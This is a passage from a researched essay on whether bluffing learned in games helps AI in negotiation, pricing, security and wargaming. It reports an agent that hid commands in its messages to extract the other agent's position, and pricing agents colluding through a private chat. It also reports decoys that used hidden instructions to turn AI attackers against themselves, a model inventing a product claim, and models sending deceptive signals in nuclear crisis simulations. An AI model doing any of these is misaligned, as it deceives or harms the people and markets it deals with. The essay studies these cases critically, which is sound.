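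The researchers found numerous cases of agents feigning interest in items, although nobody had programmed them to bluff. In one conversation, two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, and four books and a ball were worth nothing. The agent asked for everything except the ball, then gave up the books and kept the hats, scoring the maximum 10 points. Its human partner scored 6. Two honest negotiators could easily have reached the same division, so the example doesn't show that the bluff gained anything. The researchers did not report how often the agents bluffed or how much they gained by it.

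They did test the agents on people who thought they were talking to another person.

| Agent | Agent's average score | Human partner's average | Deals reached | Agent's average when there was a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| With reward training | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| With planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| With both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

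The agent with both improvements was the only one to outscore its human partners, but it scored slightly fewer points than the agent that only imitated people. Its goal was to score points for itself. Outscoring its partners would have been a success in poker, where only the difference between the players counts. Two people bargaining with each other averaged 6.0 points and reached a deal 80.1% of the time.

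The trained agents tended to repeat the same demand, and Lewis and colleagues blame their practice partner, a frozen model that usually gave in. Against that model, the agent with both improvements reached a deal 94.4% of the time and averaged 8.3 points. People often preferred to take nothing rather than give in to a stubborn opponent. The simulator had the rules and the points exactly right, but the agent learned a tactic that often failed with people because the simulated partner did not respond to stubbornness as they do.

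### Why exaggeration loses deals

Some lost deals are unavoidable even when both sides bargain rationally. Suppose a buyer's value for an item and a seller's cost are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and each side knows only its own figure. Each writes down a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices.

Chatterjee and Samuelson worked out an equilibrium for this game in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). Among those with any chance of trading, a buyer offers two-thirds of the item's value to them plus $8.33, and a seller asks for two-thirds of their cost plus $25. A buyer who values the item at $60 therefore offers $48.33, and a seller with a cost of $40 asks for $51.67. The offer is below the asking price, so they don't trade, even though a trade would have given them a gain of $20 to share.

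In this equilibrium, the two sides trade only when the gain is at least $25. They miss 44% of the deals that would have benefited both, but these are the deals with the smallest gains and account for 16% of the total possible gains. Neither side can fix this alone, since a buyer who offered the full value would get a worse price. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) cites Myerson and Satterthwaite's more general result that when both sides have private information, no voluntary arrangement can in general guarantee that every worthwhile trade happens.

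In a zero-sum game, the players have no joint gain to lose by failing to agree. A program trained only on Stratego or heads-up poker would therefore never have to weigh a better price against the risk of losing the deal.

### What predicted good deals in a large competition

For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues recruited 253 people to write instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so only the instructions differed. Every agent bargained with every other over the price of a chair, the terms of a rental and the terms of a job. In the rental and job negotiations, both sides could gain by trading concessions on different issues. The published version covers more than 180,000 negotiations, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, but the figures here come from an earlier analysis of about 120,000.

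The researchers had GPT-4.5 rate how warm and how dominant each set of instructions was. Warm agents reached more deals and left the other side more satisfied. In the rental and job negotiations, they also earned more points overall, but only because they reached more deals. They got less from each deal than colder agents did. Dominant agents got more from their deals, but the two sides combined got less. Walsh reports that aggressive agents were also more likely to reach an impasse, much like the most stubborn Facebook agents.

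Bluffing is different from dominance, and the researchers did not measure it separately. The agent best at claiming value instead hid commands in its messages that made the other agent reveal its bargaining position, then pressed for better terms by asking "how am I supposed to do that?" This resembles paying an informant in the betting game, except that the information was free. The other side's satisfaction with this agent was in the lowest 4% of the competition.

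The overall winner planned privately before negotiating and took precautions against attacks of this kind. It reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for the other side's satisfaction. It evidently kept its plans secret without having to mislead anyone, which suggests that concealment may be a more useful lesson from games than bluffing.

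The competition has some limits as evidence. People chose their own instructions, so the warmer instructions may also have been better written. The satisfaction ratings came from other agents, although similar ratings by people correlated with them at 0.54. Each negotiation was a single encounter, so satisfaction only hints at whether the parties would be willing to deal again. One of the researchers, Jared Curhan, told MIT Sloan that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it can't reasonably leave.

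### Agents that bargain for real people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had Claude bargain over real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then negotiated on their behalf without consulting them again. The Claude agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

Anthropic also ran three parallel markets whose deals nobody carried out. In two of the four markets, it randomly assigned each person's agent to run on either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same one for $38.

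Some employees asked for hard bargaining, such as very low opening offers. This had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale, the selling price or the buying price. Items from sellers who asked for it sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which explained almost all of the difference. With 69 people, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The participants were also colleagues trading small items, so they had little reason to deceive each other.

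Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled follow-up in which employees' agents traded books, again found that the choice of model affected bargaining results more than the instructions did. The agents traded well, and most of the market's shortcomings came from how little they knew about the people they represented. Understanding those people better would therefore have helped the agents more than outwitting the other side. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of the books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

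The best-known commercial example involves even less bluffing. Van Hoek and colleagues' *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022) describes how the retailer used software from a company called Pactum to renegotiate contracts with suppliers too small for its buyers to deal with individually. In a pilot, the software reached agreement with 64% of suppliers, against a target of 20%, and saved an average of 1.5%. It looked for trades, such as better payment terms for one side in return for something the other wanted. These are company figures from a pilot without a control group. They show that automated bargaining can save money without poker-like deception.

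### Tests that counted the lies

*PieArena* (2026) comes closer to measuring what negotiators gain by lying. It tested language models in business-school negotiations, including 144 completed sessions against students. Negotiators who lied more than the other side tended to get a slightly larger share of the gains, while those with better reputations tended to get a slightly smaller one. We would expect this pattern if bluffing gets a better price but harms future business. However, this is a correlation, and models that lie more may also differ in how hard they bargain.

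In contract bidding simulated by Ying and colleagues, agents did no better when they were explicitly allowed to deceive. In single-round bidding, permission raised GPT-5's density of deceptive claims from 0.64 to 0.78, but its win rate didn't improve and stayed below 12%. In longer exchanges, strong models without step-by-step reasoning won 80% of the time when their instructions didn't mention deception and 66% when the instructions allowed it. The agents often deceived even without permission, so the comparison shows only the effect of more deception. Honest agents might have done worse than either group.

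Other experiments suggest that language models are bad at choosing when to bluff. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, agents with private information made softer opening offers and conceded more, so the information did not get them a better price. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared nine models with a calculated equilibrium in 2,160 supply-chain negotiations. Buyers sometimes pretended that demand for their product was low, but not in the situations where this is profitable in theory. Ataraxos and the poker programs are good at choosing when to bluff, so in principle the same training method could teach a supply-chain agent when to understate demand, provided that the simulated supplier was realistic.

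AI negotiators can lose more through much simpler mistakes than through poor bluffing. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes a negotiation between a GPT-5.1 buyer and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller that included a false claim about cost and ended without a trade. The seller refused a final price that would have given it 3.6 of the 4.2 available. In 13 other negotiations, Sonnet tried to accept a deal at a loss even though it had access to its own value or cost, and a safeguard stopped it. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer's agent that had $500 to spend on an iPhone and agreed to pay $900.

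None of these experiments followed the parties into later deals, but *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites a field experiment on repeat business. Anderson and Simester (2010) studied customers who had recently paid more for an item that the seller later discounted. Those who saw deeper discounts placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months, and the effect was largest among the most valuable customers. The seller had not lied to these customers. They had only learned that they could have paid less, as customers also do when they discover a seller's bluff.

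If an exposed bluff had an effect of that size, it would cost $148 of the $1,000 in profit that a customer would otherwise bring in. A bluff with a one-in-four chance of exposure would then have to gain more than $37 to be worthwhile. The true cost could be much larger or smaller, since catching someone in a lie is different from seeing a discount.

### Learning to bid

Auctions are better suited to the training methods from games, because an auction has written rules and bidders usually can't talk. Auctions also reward legal concealment. In a sealed first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid, so everyone bids less than the item is worth to them.

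Suppose there are two bidders, and each values the item at anything from 0 to 100 with equal probability. If the rival always bids half of their value, a bid of b wins with probability b/50, for any b up to 50. A bidder with value v therefore gains

(v − b) × b/50

on average, which is highest when b = v/2. Bidding half is the best reply to bidding half, so it is an equilibrium.

In *Learning Equilibria in Symmetric Auction Games Using Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Bichler, Fichtl and colleagues trained neural networks to bid through self-play. In auctions with a known solution, the networks came close to it. The same method can suggest strategies for auctions that nobody has solved mathematically. The results from the solved auctions, where researchers can check the answer, are good evidence that the method transfers to simulated markets.

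The learned strategy is only as good as its assumptions about rivals' values. Suppose a bidder who values an item at 80 has learned to bid 40, but the rival values it at no more than 50 and still bids half its value. A bid of 25 would always win, so the trained bidder gains 40 instead of 55. Bidders in real auctions rarely know the distribution of their rivals' values, although a company that bids every day can estimate it from past results.

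Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, let simple learning programs bid against each other in repeated auctions. In second-price auctions, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid, the programs learned to bid competitively. In first-price auctions, they often settled on bids far below the competitive level, which benefited both bidders at the seller's expense. The programs had in effect stopped competing rather than outwitted each other. Telling each program the lowest bid that would have won made the bidding more competitive.

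### Pricing programs that learn not to compete

Sellers can do the same with prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had learning programs repeatedly set the prices of competing products in a simulated market. Each program received the last round's prices and learned only from its own profits. With two sellers, profits typically ended up 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

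The researchers then forced one program to cut its price. The other responded by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The programs had learned to punish undercutting and then resume cooperating, although they exchanged no messages and had not been instructed to cooperate.

Repetition explains why this pays. Suppose two sellers each earn 50 a month at a high price. One of them could undercut the other slightly and earn almost 100 this month, but the price war that followed would leave both with nothing from then on. Write δ for how much a seller values next month's profit compared with this month's. Keeping the price high is worth

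50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50/(1 − δ),

which is at least 100 when δ is 1/2 or more. If the sellers met only once, δ would be zero and both would undercut. With four sellers, each earns only 25 from the high price, so δ has to be at least 3/4. Calvano and colleagues likewise found that their programs' profits fell to 56% of the way to monopoly with four sellers, from 85% with two.

Keeping prices high requires nearly the opposite of what Stratego rewards. A Stratego player hides its intentions and randomises, but a seller who wants high prices has to be predictable, so that its rival expects a price cut to be punished and high prices to return afterwards. If one seller cut prices at random to keep the other guessing, it would set off price wars that hurt both. High prices benefit only the sellers, at their customers' expense.

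The simulated programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, far more than a shop could run with real customers. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), by Assad, Clark and colleagues, provides some evidence from a real market, German petrol stations. The researchers had no list of stations that used pricing software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Profit margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with nearby competitors. Where there were two or three stations, margins rose only if all had adopted the software. This fits learned cooperation better than exploiting competitors, although the researchers could not inspect the software.

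Language models can reach high prices much faster. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents based on these models did so without any instruction to collude. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) lists collusion among the failures found in groups of Claude agents. In pricing experiments with three to eight sellers, agents with a private chat channel agreed on a minimum price by the third round. Agents without the channel used the public order book to match each other's prices to the penny.

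### Companies founded on poker research

Several poker researchers have started companies. EquiLibre Technologies, based in Prague, applies methods from game research to trading. Its co-founder Martin Schmid helped build DeepStack and listed EquiLibre as one of his affiliations on the Generals.io paper by Straka and colleagues. The game results are well documented, but they are not direct evidence of transfer because neither DeepStack's matches nor the Generals.io games tested a trading strategy.

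Trading firms have good reason to keep their methods secret, since competitors could copy a profitable strategy or trade against it. Even when profits are known, it can take years to distinguish them from luck. A fund has a good record if its average yearly return above a safe investment equals the standard deviation of its returns, yet that average takes four years to reach two standard errors above zero. If the average is half as large, it takes 16 years. A firm that makes many small, independent trades can rule out luck sooner. Its profits might still come from faster computers or better price forecasts, so outsiders would also need to know how the firm performed without the methods from games.

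Tuomas Sandholm, co-creator of Libratus and Pluribus, founded Strategic Machine for commercial uses and Strategy Robot for defence. When Carnegie Mellon announced Pluribus in 2019, it said that the two companies had exclusively licensed the strategic reasoning technology from Sandholm's laboratory. It listed Strategic Machine's fields as poker, gaming, business and medicine. The licence shows that Sandholm expects the technology to be useful, but the announcement gave no results from business or medicine, so it is not evidence that the technology works there.

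Sandholm had a much better documented business success with an earlier company, CombineNet. It ran auctions where suppliers could describe their costs and conditions in detail, for example by offering a discount if they won two routes together. Software then found the best combination of offers. Sandholm reported in *Expressive Commerce and Its Application to Sourcing* (2007) that the company had handled $35 billion of purchasing and, by its own estimate, saved its customers $4.4 billion. The savings came from helping suppliers reveal more about what they could do cheaply, and bluffing would have interfered with that.

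Independent assessments might be easier to find if business researchers took more interest in game-playing AI. Robbins notes in *The Games AIs Play* that most research on the subject appears in technical publications and that business scholars have engaged with it only to a limited extent.

### Poker-playing fund managers

Human careers might help show whether poker skill carries over to business, since people have done both for much longer than computers have. Lu, Mortal and Ray (*Hedge Fund Hold'em*, 2022) looked up hedge fund managers in poker tournament records and found that those who did well in tournaments also tended to run better-performing funds.

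The result can't show that poker made anyone a better investor. Someone who is quick with probabilities and calm after a loss would probably do well at both without learning either from the other. Experience in finance could also have improved the managers' poker. Researchers could test whether poker helps by randomly assigning trainee traders to a poker course or an equally long course in something else, then comparing their later results. Even a positive result might come from better judgement of risk rather than skill at bluffing, since a fund manager buying shares in an ordinary market has little opportunity to bluff.

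### What commercial law permits

An agent that did learn to bluff well in business would have to stay within legal limits that don't exist in poker. These limits vary by country but are broadly similar in American and English law.

Under the American Uniform Commercial Code, a seller's opinion or praise alone does not create a warranty, so vague praise such as "the best car on the lot" is usually safe. A false statement of fact that persuades someone to sign, such as a wrong mileage, is misrepresentation. The buyer may be able to cancel the contract and can often claim damages as well. In the Moloch's Bargain experiment, a model invented the claim that a watch case was made of silicone, which would count as misrepresentation.

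Negotiators have more freedom to bluff about their own bargaining position. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact, but a comment on the rules says that statements about an acceptable settlement ordinarily aren't statements of material fact. A lawyer who says "my client won't take less than $100,000" when the client would take $80,000 is usually within the rules. Inventing a rival offer is much riskier. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corporation* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had falsely claimed to have a higher offer from someone else. Both kinds of bluff are meant to get a better deal, and training a program only on profit would not favour the first.

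Silence is generally legal, with many exceptions, such as misleading half-truths and dealings where one side owes the other a special duty. Concealing information, as DeepNash did with its General, is therefore safer in business than active deception.

Financial markets forbid spoofing, one of the most poker-like bluffs. A trader can place large buy orders, intending to cancel them, to make other people believe that demand is strong, and then sell to them at a higher price. The United States explicitly banned spoofing in its futures markets in 2010. Michael Coscia, the first person convicted under the ban, received a three-year prison sentence in 2016. An agent that practised in a market simulator without the ban could discover spoofing by itself, so its developers would have to include the ban and the chance of detection in the simulator, or forbid the agent from placing such orders.

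Developers are beginning to ask lawyers about behaviour that the law leaves open. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reported in October that Anthropic, before sending its own agents to bargain, was consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

### Whether business is a game

The best-known defence of bluffing in business relies on a comparison with poker. Albert Carr argued in *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?*, a 1968 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, that business, like a game, has its own ethics. Nobody thinks worse of a poker player for bluffing, because all the players expect it. In Carr's view, businesspeople who stay within the law may likewise conceal and exaggerate in ways that would be wrong among friends, and those who refuse put themselves at a disadvantage.

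Daryl Koehn replied in *Business and Game-Playing* (1997) that the analogy between business and poker is false. Poker players choose to sit down, know the rules and can leave. Business has no clear boundary, because people have to work and buy food whether or not they want to take part, and a deal can harm employees or neighbours who had no part in it.

Carr's argument is strongest when two professional buyers exaggerate their limits to each other, since both expect it and neither relies on what the other says. It is much weaker when one side doesn't know a game is going on. AI agents could make such cases more common. In Project Deal, people whose agents ran on the weaker model got worse prices but rated their deals just as fair as other participants rated theirs.

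## Evidence from patrols, cyber decoys and war simulations

Some security forces used game theory to be less predictable to adversaries long before Ataraxos existed. In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to decide when to set up checkpoints on the roads into the airport and where to send patrols with dogs. Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California built ARMOR and described it in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (2008). The group later built PROTECT, which the US Coast Guard started using in 2011 to plan patrols in Boston harbour.

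### Patrols that an attacker can study

An attacker who watches a harbour for long enough can learn how often patrol boats visit each part of it. ARMOR and PROTECT account for this by solving a leader–follower (Stackelberg) game. The defender, as leader, commits to a policy. The attacker, as follower, observes that policy before choosing a target but does not know the outcome of each day's random draw.

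Suppose an airport has one patrol team and two terminals, A and B, and an attack succeeds only where the team is absent. The attacker gains 2 from a successful attack at A and 1 at B. The airport loses 1 at A and 4 at B. If the team covers A with probability p, attacking A is worth 2(1 − p) to the attacker and attacking B is worth p. These are equal when p is 2/3.

The airport should cover A slightly less often than that, say on 66% of days. An attack on A is then worth 0.68 to the attacker and an attack on B is worth 0.66, so the attacker chooses A, and the airport's expected loss is 0.34. If the attacker could not observe the policy, in equilibrium the team would be at A two-thirds of the time, the attacker would choose A 80% of the time, and the airport would lose 0.8 on average. The airport therefore gains by letting the attacker learn its patrol frequencies. In a zero-sum game, revealing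 them would make no difference.

The calculation depends heavily on what the attacker wants. An attacker who valued the two terminals equally would choose B, and the airport's expected loss would be 4 × 0.66 = 2.64. Tambe's group knew about this problem, so ARMOR allows for several types of attacker, and PROTECT assumes that attackers are more likely to choose better targets but don't always choose the best one.

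For both programs, the researchers listed the real targets, asked security officers what each was worth, and used optimisation software to calculate the schedule. Neither program learned its strategy from a board game or through self-play. This supports modelling each new problem directly, but it isn't evidence that anything learned in Stratego would help.

It is also hard to tell how well the schedules worked, because terrorist attacks on any one airport or harbour are too rare for their number to show an effect. The airport police found guns at checkpoints that ARMOR had scheduled, but randomly timed checkpoints would have found some too. In Boston, a Coast Guard team played attackers before and after the Coast Guard began using PROTECT, and found the later patrols more effective. That is better evidence, although it can't rule out the effect of other changes in the harbour.

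Fare evasion is common enough to measure. Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues tested game-theoretic patrols on Los Angeles Metro trains in *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty and a Case Study on a Real Transit System* (2014). These patrols caught more fare evaders than patrols that combined random schedules with human judgement. However, the number caught is an awkward measure of security, since a patrol that deterred all fare evasion would catch nobody. Fare evaders also put much less effort into studying patrols than a terrorist might.

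### Decoys on computer networks

A network decoy is in effect a bluff, a machine or file that looks useful but has no legitimate purpose. Anyone who touches it is probably an intruder. Suppose a network has 20 real machines and 5 decoys that an attacker can't tell apart. If the attacker probes three machines at random, they will touch at least one decoy about half the time.

The Tularosa study tested decoys on more than 130 professional red teamers, whom organisations hire to test their security by attacking their systems. The researchers varied whether the network contained decoys and whether they told the attackers that deception might be present. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter et al., 2021) compared the attackers' progress and reported that decoys combined with a warning had the greatest effect on their behaviour, compared with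 a network that had neither.

A warning about decoys gives away part of the trick, but it can still help the defender by making the attacker doubt the real machines too. In the betting game, the caller's decision is also hard because the caller knows that some bets are bluffs. If a warning leads an attacker to spend an hour checking each machine before touching it, a network of 20 real machines and 5 decoys takes 25 hours to check, 20 of them spent on real machines. The study is good evidence that deception can help a defender, but people designed the decoys, so it doesn't test whether a program can learn to place them.

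In the second CAGE Challenge, a public competition, programs learned to defend a simulated network and could set up decoy services, among other actions. Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, whose entry came second, then tested their trained defenders on altered networks and against an unfamiliar attacker. They report in *Beyond CAGE* (2022) that every version did worse on the altered networks. Performance also fell against the new attacker, even though its strategy was less efficient than the ones in training. Like the poker programs that met unfamiliar bets, these defenders had policies that transferred poorly to situations close to those in training.

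Retraining has looked more promising. In *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* (2023), Hammar and Stadler collected statistics from an emulated network, which runs real software on virtual machines, and used them to build a faster simulation. They trained an attacker and a defender in the simulation by self-play, then tested the resulting defence on the emulated network. This is a transfer of method, and the test provided at least a partial check on the simulation. However, the defender was learning when to respond to a possible intrusion and did not need to deceive anyone.

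AI attackers may be especially easy to deceive. In *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, Pasquini and colleagues (2024) set up vulnerable decoy services containing hidden instructions for any language model that attacked them. The instructions disrupted the attack or turned it against the attacker's machine more than 95% of the time. Newer models may resist such instructions better, and the method wouldn't work on a human attacker.

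Lennart Maschmeyer of Georgia Tech argues more broadly that AI favours defenders. In the abstract of his October seminar, *Deception and Detection* (MIT Security Studies Program, 2026), he argues that attackers need creative deception to enter a system and stay hidden, which is difficult for AI models, while defenders mostly need to recognise patterns, which the models do very well. He expects the defenders' advantage to grow as the stakes rise.

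If Maschmeyer is right, skill at bluffing in games has so far done little to help cyber attackers. But models have become much better at hacking over the past year, so the argument could soon be out of date. The argument also concerns detection rather than decoys. Deception is easier for defenders who use decoys than for intruders, because the defenders own the network and can prepare everything in advance.

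### Poker research at the Pentagon

The clearest link between game-playing AI and the military is Tuomas Sandholm's defence company, Strategy Robot. According to a Wired report excerpted by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019), the company was adapting his laboratory's technology for government uses such as wargames and planning simulations. In August 2018, Strategy Robot received a two-year US Army contract worth up to $10 million to support the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon agency that works with technology companies.

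Strategy Robot received a second contract in December 2020. The database HigherGov lists it as $2.7 million from the Air Force Research Laboratory for work that ended in August 2022. In its abstract, the company says that most military settings are games of imperfect information, but that planners use simulations, tabletop exercises or "gut feel" and explore each side's options poorly. It also says it had been working on an Air Force planning problem for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff since November 2018.

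The abstract doesn't specify the planning problem, and no results are public. The second contract was for a later phase of a programme that takes earlier results into account, so somebody in the Air Force presumably thought the first phase had gone well. Outsiders can't tell whether the software produced better plans than experienced officers, or whether any commander used its plans. Secrecy is normal for this kind of work, so the lack of published results isn't evidence of failure.

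The Pentagon was still interested in May 2026, when it invited small companies to propose software that uses self-play to find approximate equilibria in large zero-sum games with hidden information, according to Sweetspot's *Game-Theoretic AI for Robust Course of Action (COA) Generation and Wargaming* (2026). Applicants needed a mature prototype and figures for its performance against expert human teams. A matching description on G2Xchange calls the ability to defeat experienced red teams "the paramount evaluation criterion".

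That is a much better test than a match against another program. But if the red team has to play inside the same simulator, it can't exploit anything the simulator leaves out. The notice also specifies zero-sum games, although two countries at war can share an interest in keeping the war small.

Ataraxos would fail at least two of the other requirements. The Pentagon wants strategies that commanders can understand, built from familiar planning components instead of one large neural network, and software that trains and runs on ordinary workstations. Nobody can read the reason for a bluff from Ataraxos's networks, and Sokota and colleagues trained it on data-centre processors. The US Office of Naval Research helped fund Ataraxos, but there is no public record of the Navy using it.

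### From simulated dogfights to real aircraft

In air combat, AI training has carried over from a simulator to military equipment. In August 2020, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which a program by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. DARPA then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that a computer can fly. AI agents first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 one flew a dogfight against a human-piloted F-16. The X-62A carried safety pilots throughout, and DARPA did not announce who won.

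For the transfer, the teams had to change more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. They could make these changes because each flight showed them where the aircraft behaved differently from the simulation. Aerodynamics is also well understood, and an aircraft doesn't change its response to the controls in order to defeat the program.

These tests are strong evidence that a learned policy can work outside a simulator, but weak evidence about bluffing. In the 2020 trials, the program received the opponent's exact position, so it had far less to infer than a Stratego player does. Even in a real dogfight, each pilot can usually see the other aircraft. A pilot can feint by starting a turn one way and then reversing, but an opponent who is watching sees the reversal almost at once.

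Combat beyond visual range involves much more hidden information, because each side depends on sensors and may not know whether the other has detected it. In May and June 2025, Saab let an AI agent from the defence company Helsing fly a Gripen E fighter in this kind of combat, including one flight against another real Gripen. The companies reported that the agent manoeuvred successfully and signalled to the pilot when to fire. They published no measure of whether it could mislead an opponent.

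### Simulated crises between language models

Military planners have also begun trying language models. Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* (2025) describes Thunderforge, a planning system that Scale AI was to build using language models and wargames between AI agents. A model that helps write plans could affect how a country threatens or reassures its rivals, even if people make every final decision.

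In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. It then publicly signalled what it intended to do and privately chose what it would actually do. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

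Both sides moved at the same time, and neither saw the other's signal until the following turn. A false signal could therefore help only by affecting what the opponent expected later.

Signals matched actions about 70% of the time overall, but only 50% for Gemini. For Claude, the rate depended on how severe the action was.

| Severity of Claude's action | Matched its signal | Milder than its signal | More severe than its signal |
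|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne interprets this as a cunning strategy of building trust when little was at stake and exploiting it later. Claude's written reasoning gives this interpretation some support, but the table exaggerates the pattern. It sorts turns by the severity of Claude's action, and when that action was very severe, there were few more severe options Claude could have signalled. Even random mismatches would therefore make severe actions tend to exceed their signals. Sorting the turns by signal would be a fairer test.

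Some of the models' worst mistakes came from misreading a record of bluffs. In one game, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly announced stronger action than it took. Near the deadline, Gemini cited this record and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 had deliberately built a reputation for being harmless.

Threats seldom made the other side back down. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from alerts to strikes. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

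### What the crisis games can and can't tell us

The rules probably explain much of this escalation. Payne's simulation gave territory to whichever side took the more severe action, in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead won the game. The contest was also zero-sum, so the two sides had no shared interest in stopping, whereas a real government could win a nuclear exchange and still lose several cities.

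An accident rule also made escalation more likely. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and accidents never made an action milder. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that this rule caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, both after GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action. Payne reports this but still mistakenly cites those two wars as a sign that GPT-5.2 was willing to go that far.

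The role descriptions may also have affected the results. The instructions described one of the two leaders as "unpredictable" and "cunning", so a model that praised its own unpredictability may just have been playing the part. Payne replies that the models kept their distinctive styles whichever leader they played. That is a reasonable answer for differences between the models, but the descriptions could still have affected how much they all escalated.

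The number of games was also small. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and won six of eight with a deadline. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 6% of the time. The deadline games also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not have caused the difference.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, simulated a similar crisis without giving either side a goal, and the models avoided war, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suspect that the goal matters more than the model's disposition, but they ran each version only a few times. Their models could also write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, which might explain the difference from Payne's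 results.

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) offers another explanation. Models learn from public writing on nuclear strategy, which is mostly about threats and resolve and much less about accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. A model could therefore learn to take other people's bluffs literally. Panda and Reddie argue that games between models show how models behave, not how human leaders behave in a crisis.

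Leo Keay is more optimistic about simulations. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, he describes running scenarios hundreds of times with an AI model that had been given military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from human wargames. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and most conflicts ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining. Human exercises led him to similar conclusions about when a country might first use nuclear weapons. This agreement is encouraging, but the results are not fully independent because the model had been given material from human wargames.

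A larger test suggests that the result of any single run can be misleading. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by international relations experts and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers. When the researchers asked escalation questions five times each, all five answers matched for only 43% of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose not to escalate more often than any other model, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

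The country mattered as well. According to Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The difference might reflect prejudice or a sensible judgement about the two countries' positions, and the benchmark can't distinguish between them. (Scale AI, which helped to create the benchmark, also sells AI to the Pentagon.)

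Prompt wording can also have a large effect. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) put eight models in a dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion, while a reminder of law and self-determination strongly reduced escalation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models refused to answer direct questions about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Models may therefore do things in a simulation that they would refuse to recommend to a government.

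*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Schneider et al., 2024) found some escalation in all five models tested, with rare nuclear use and no easily predictable pattern. Those models are now long out of date. In the newer studies, the finding that escalation is hard to predict has held up better than the idea that language models always escalate.

These experiments show that general-purpose models already send false signals in a crisis without special training, often with poor judgement, but they don't measure skill transfer. *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (Matlin, 2026) argues that nobody should use such wargames to inform military planning without a safety case that others can audit. One reason is that a language model may both choose a side's moves and decide what happens as a result. If it wrongly treats threats as effective,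 it can make them succeed in the simulation.

### Lawful tricks and misread threats

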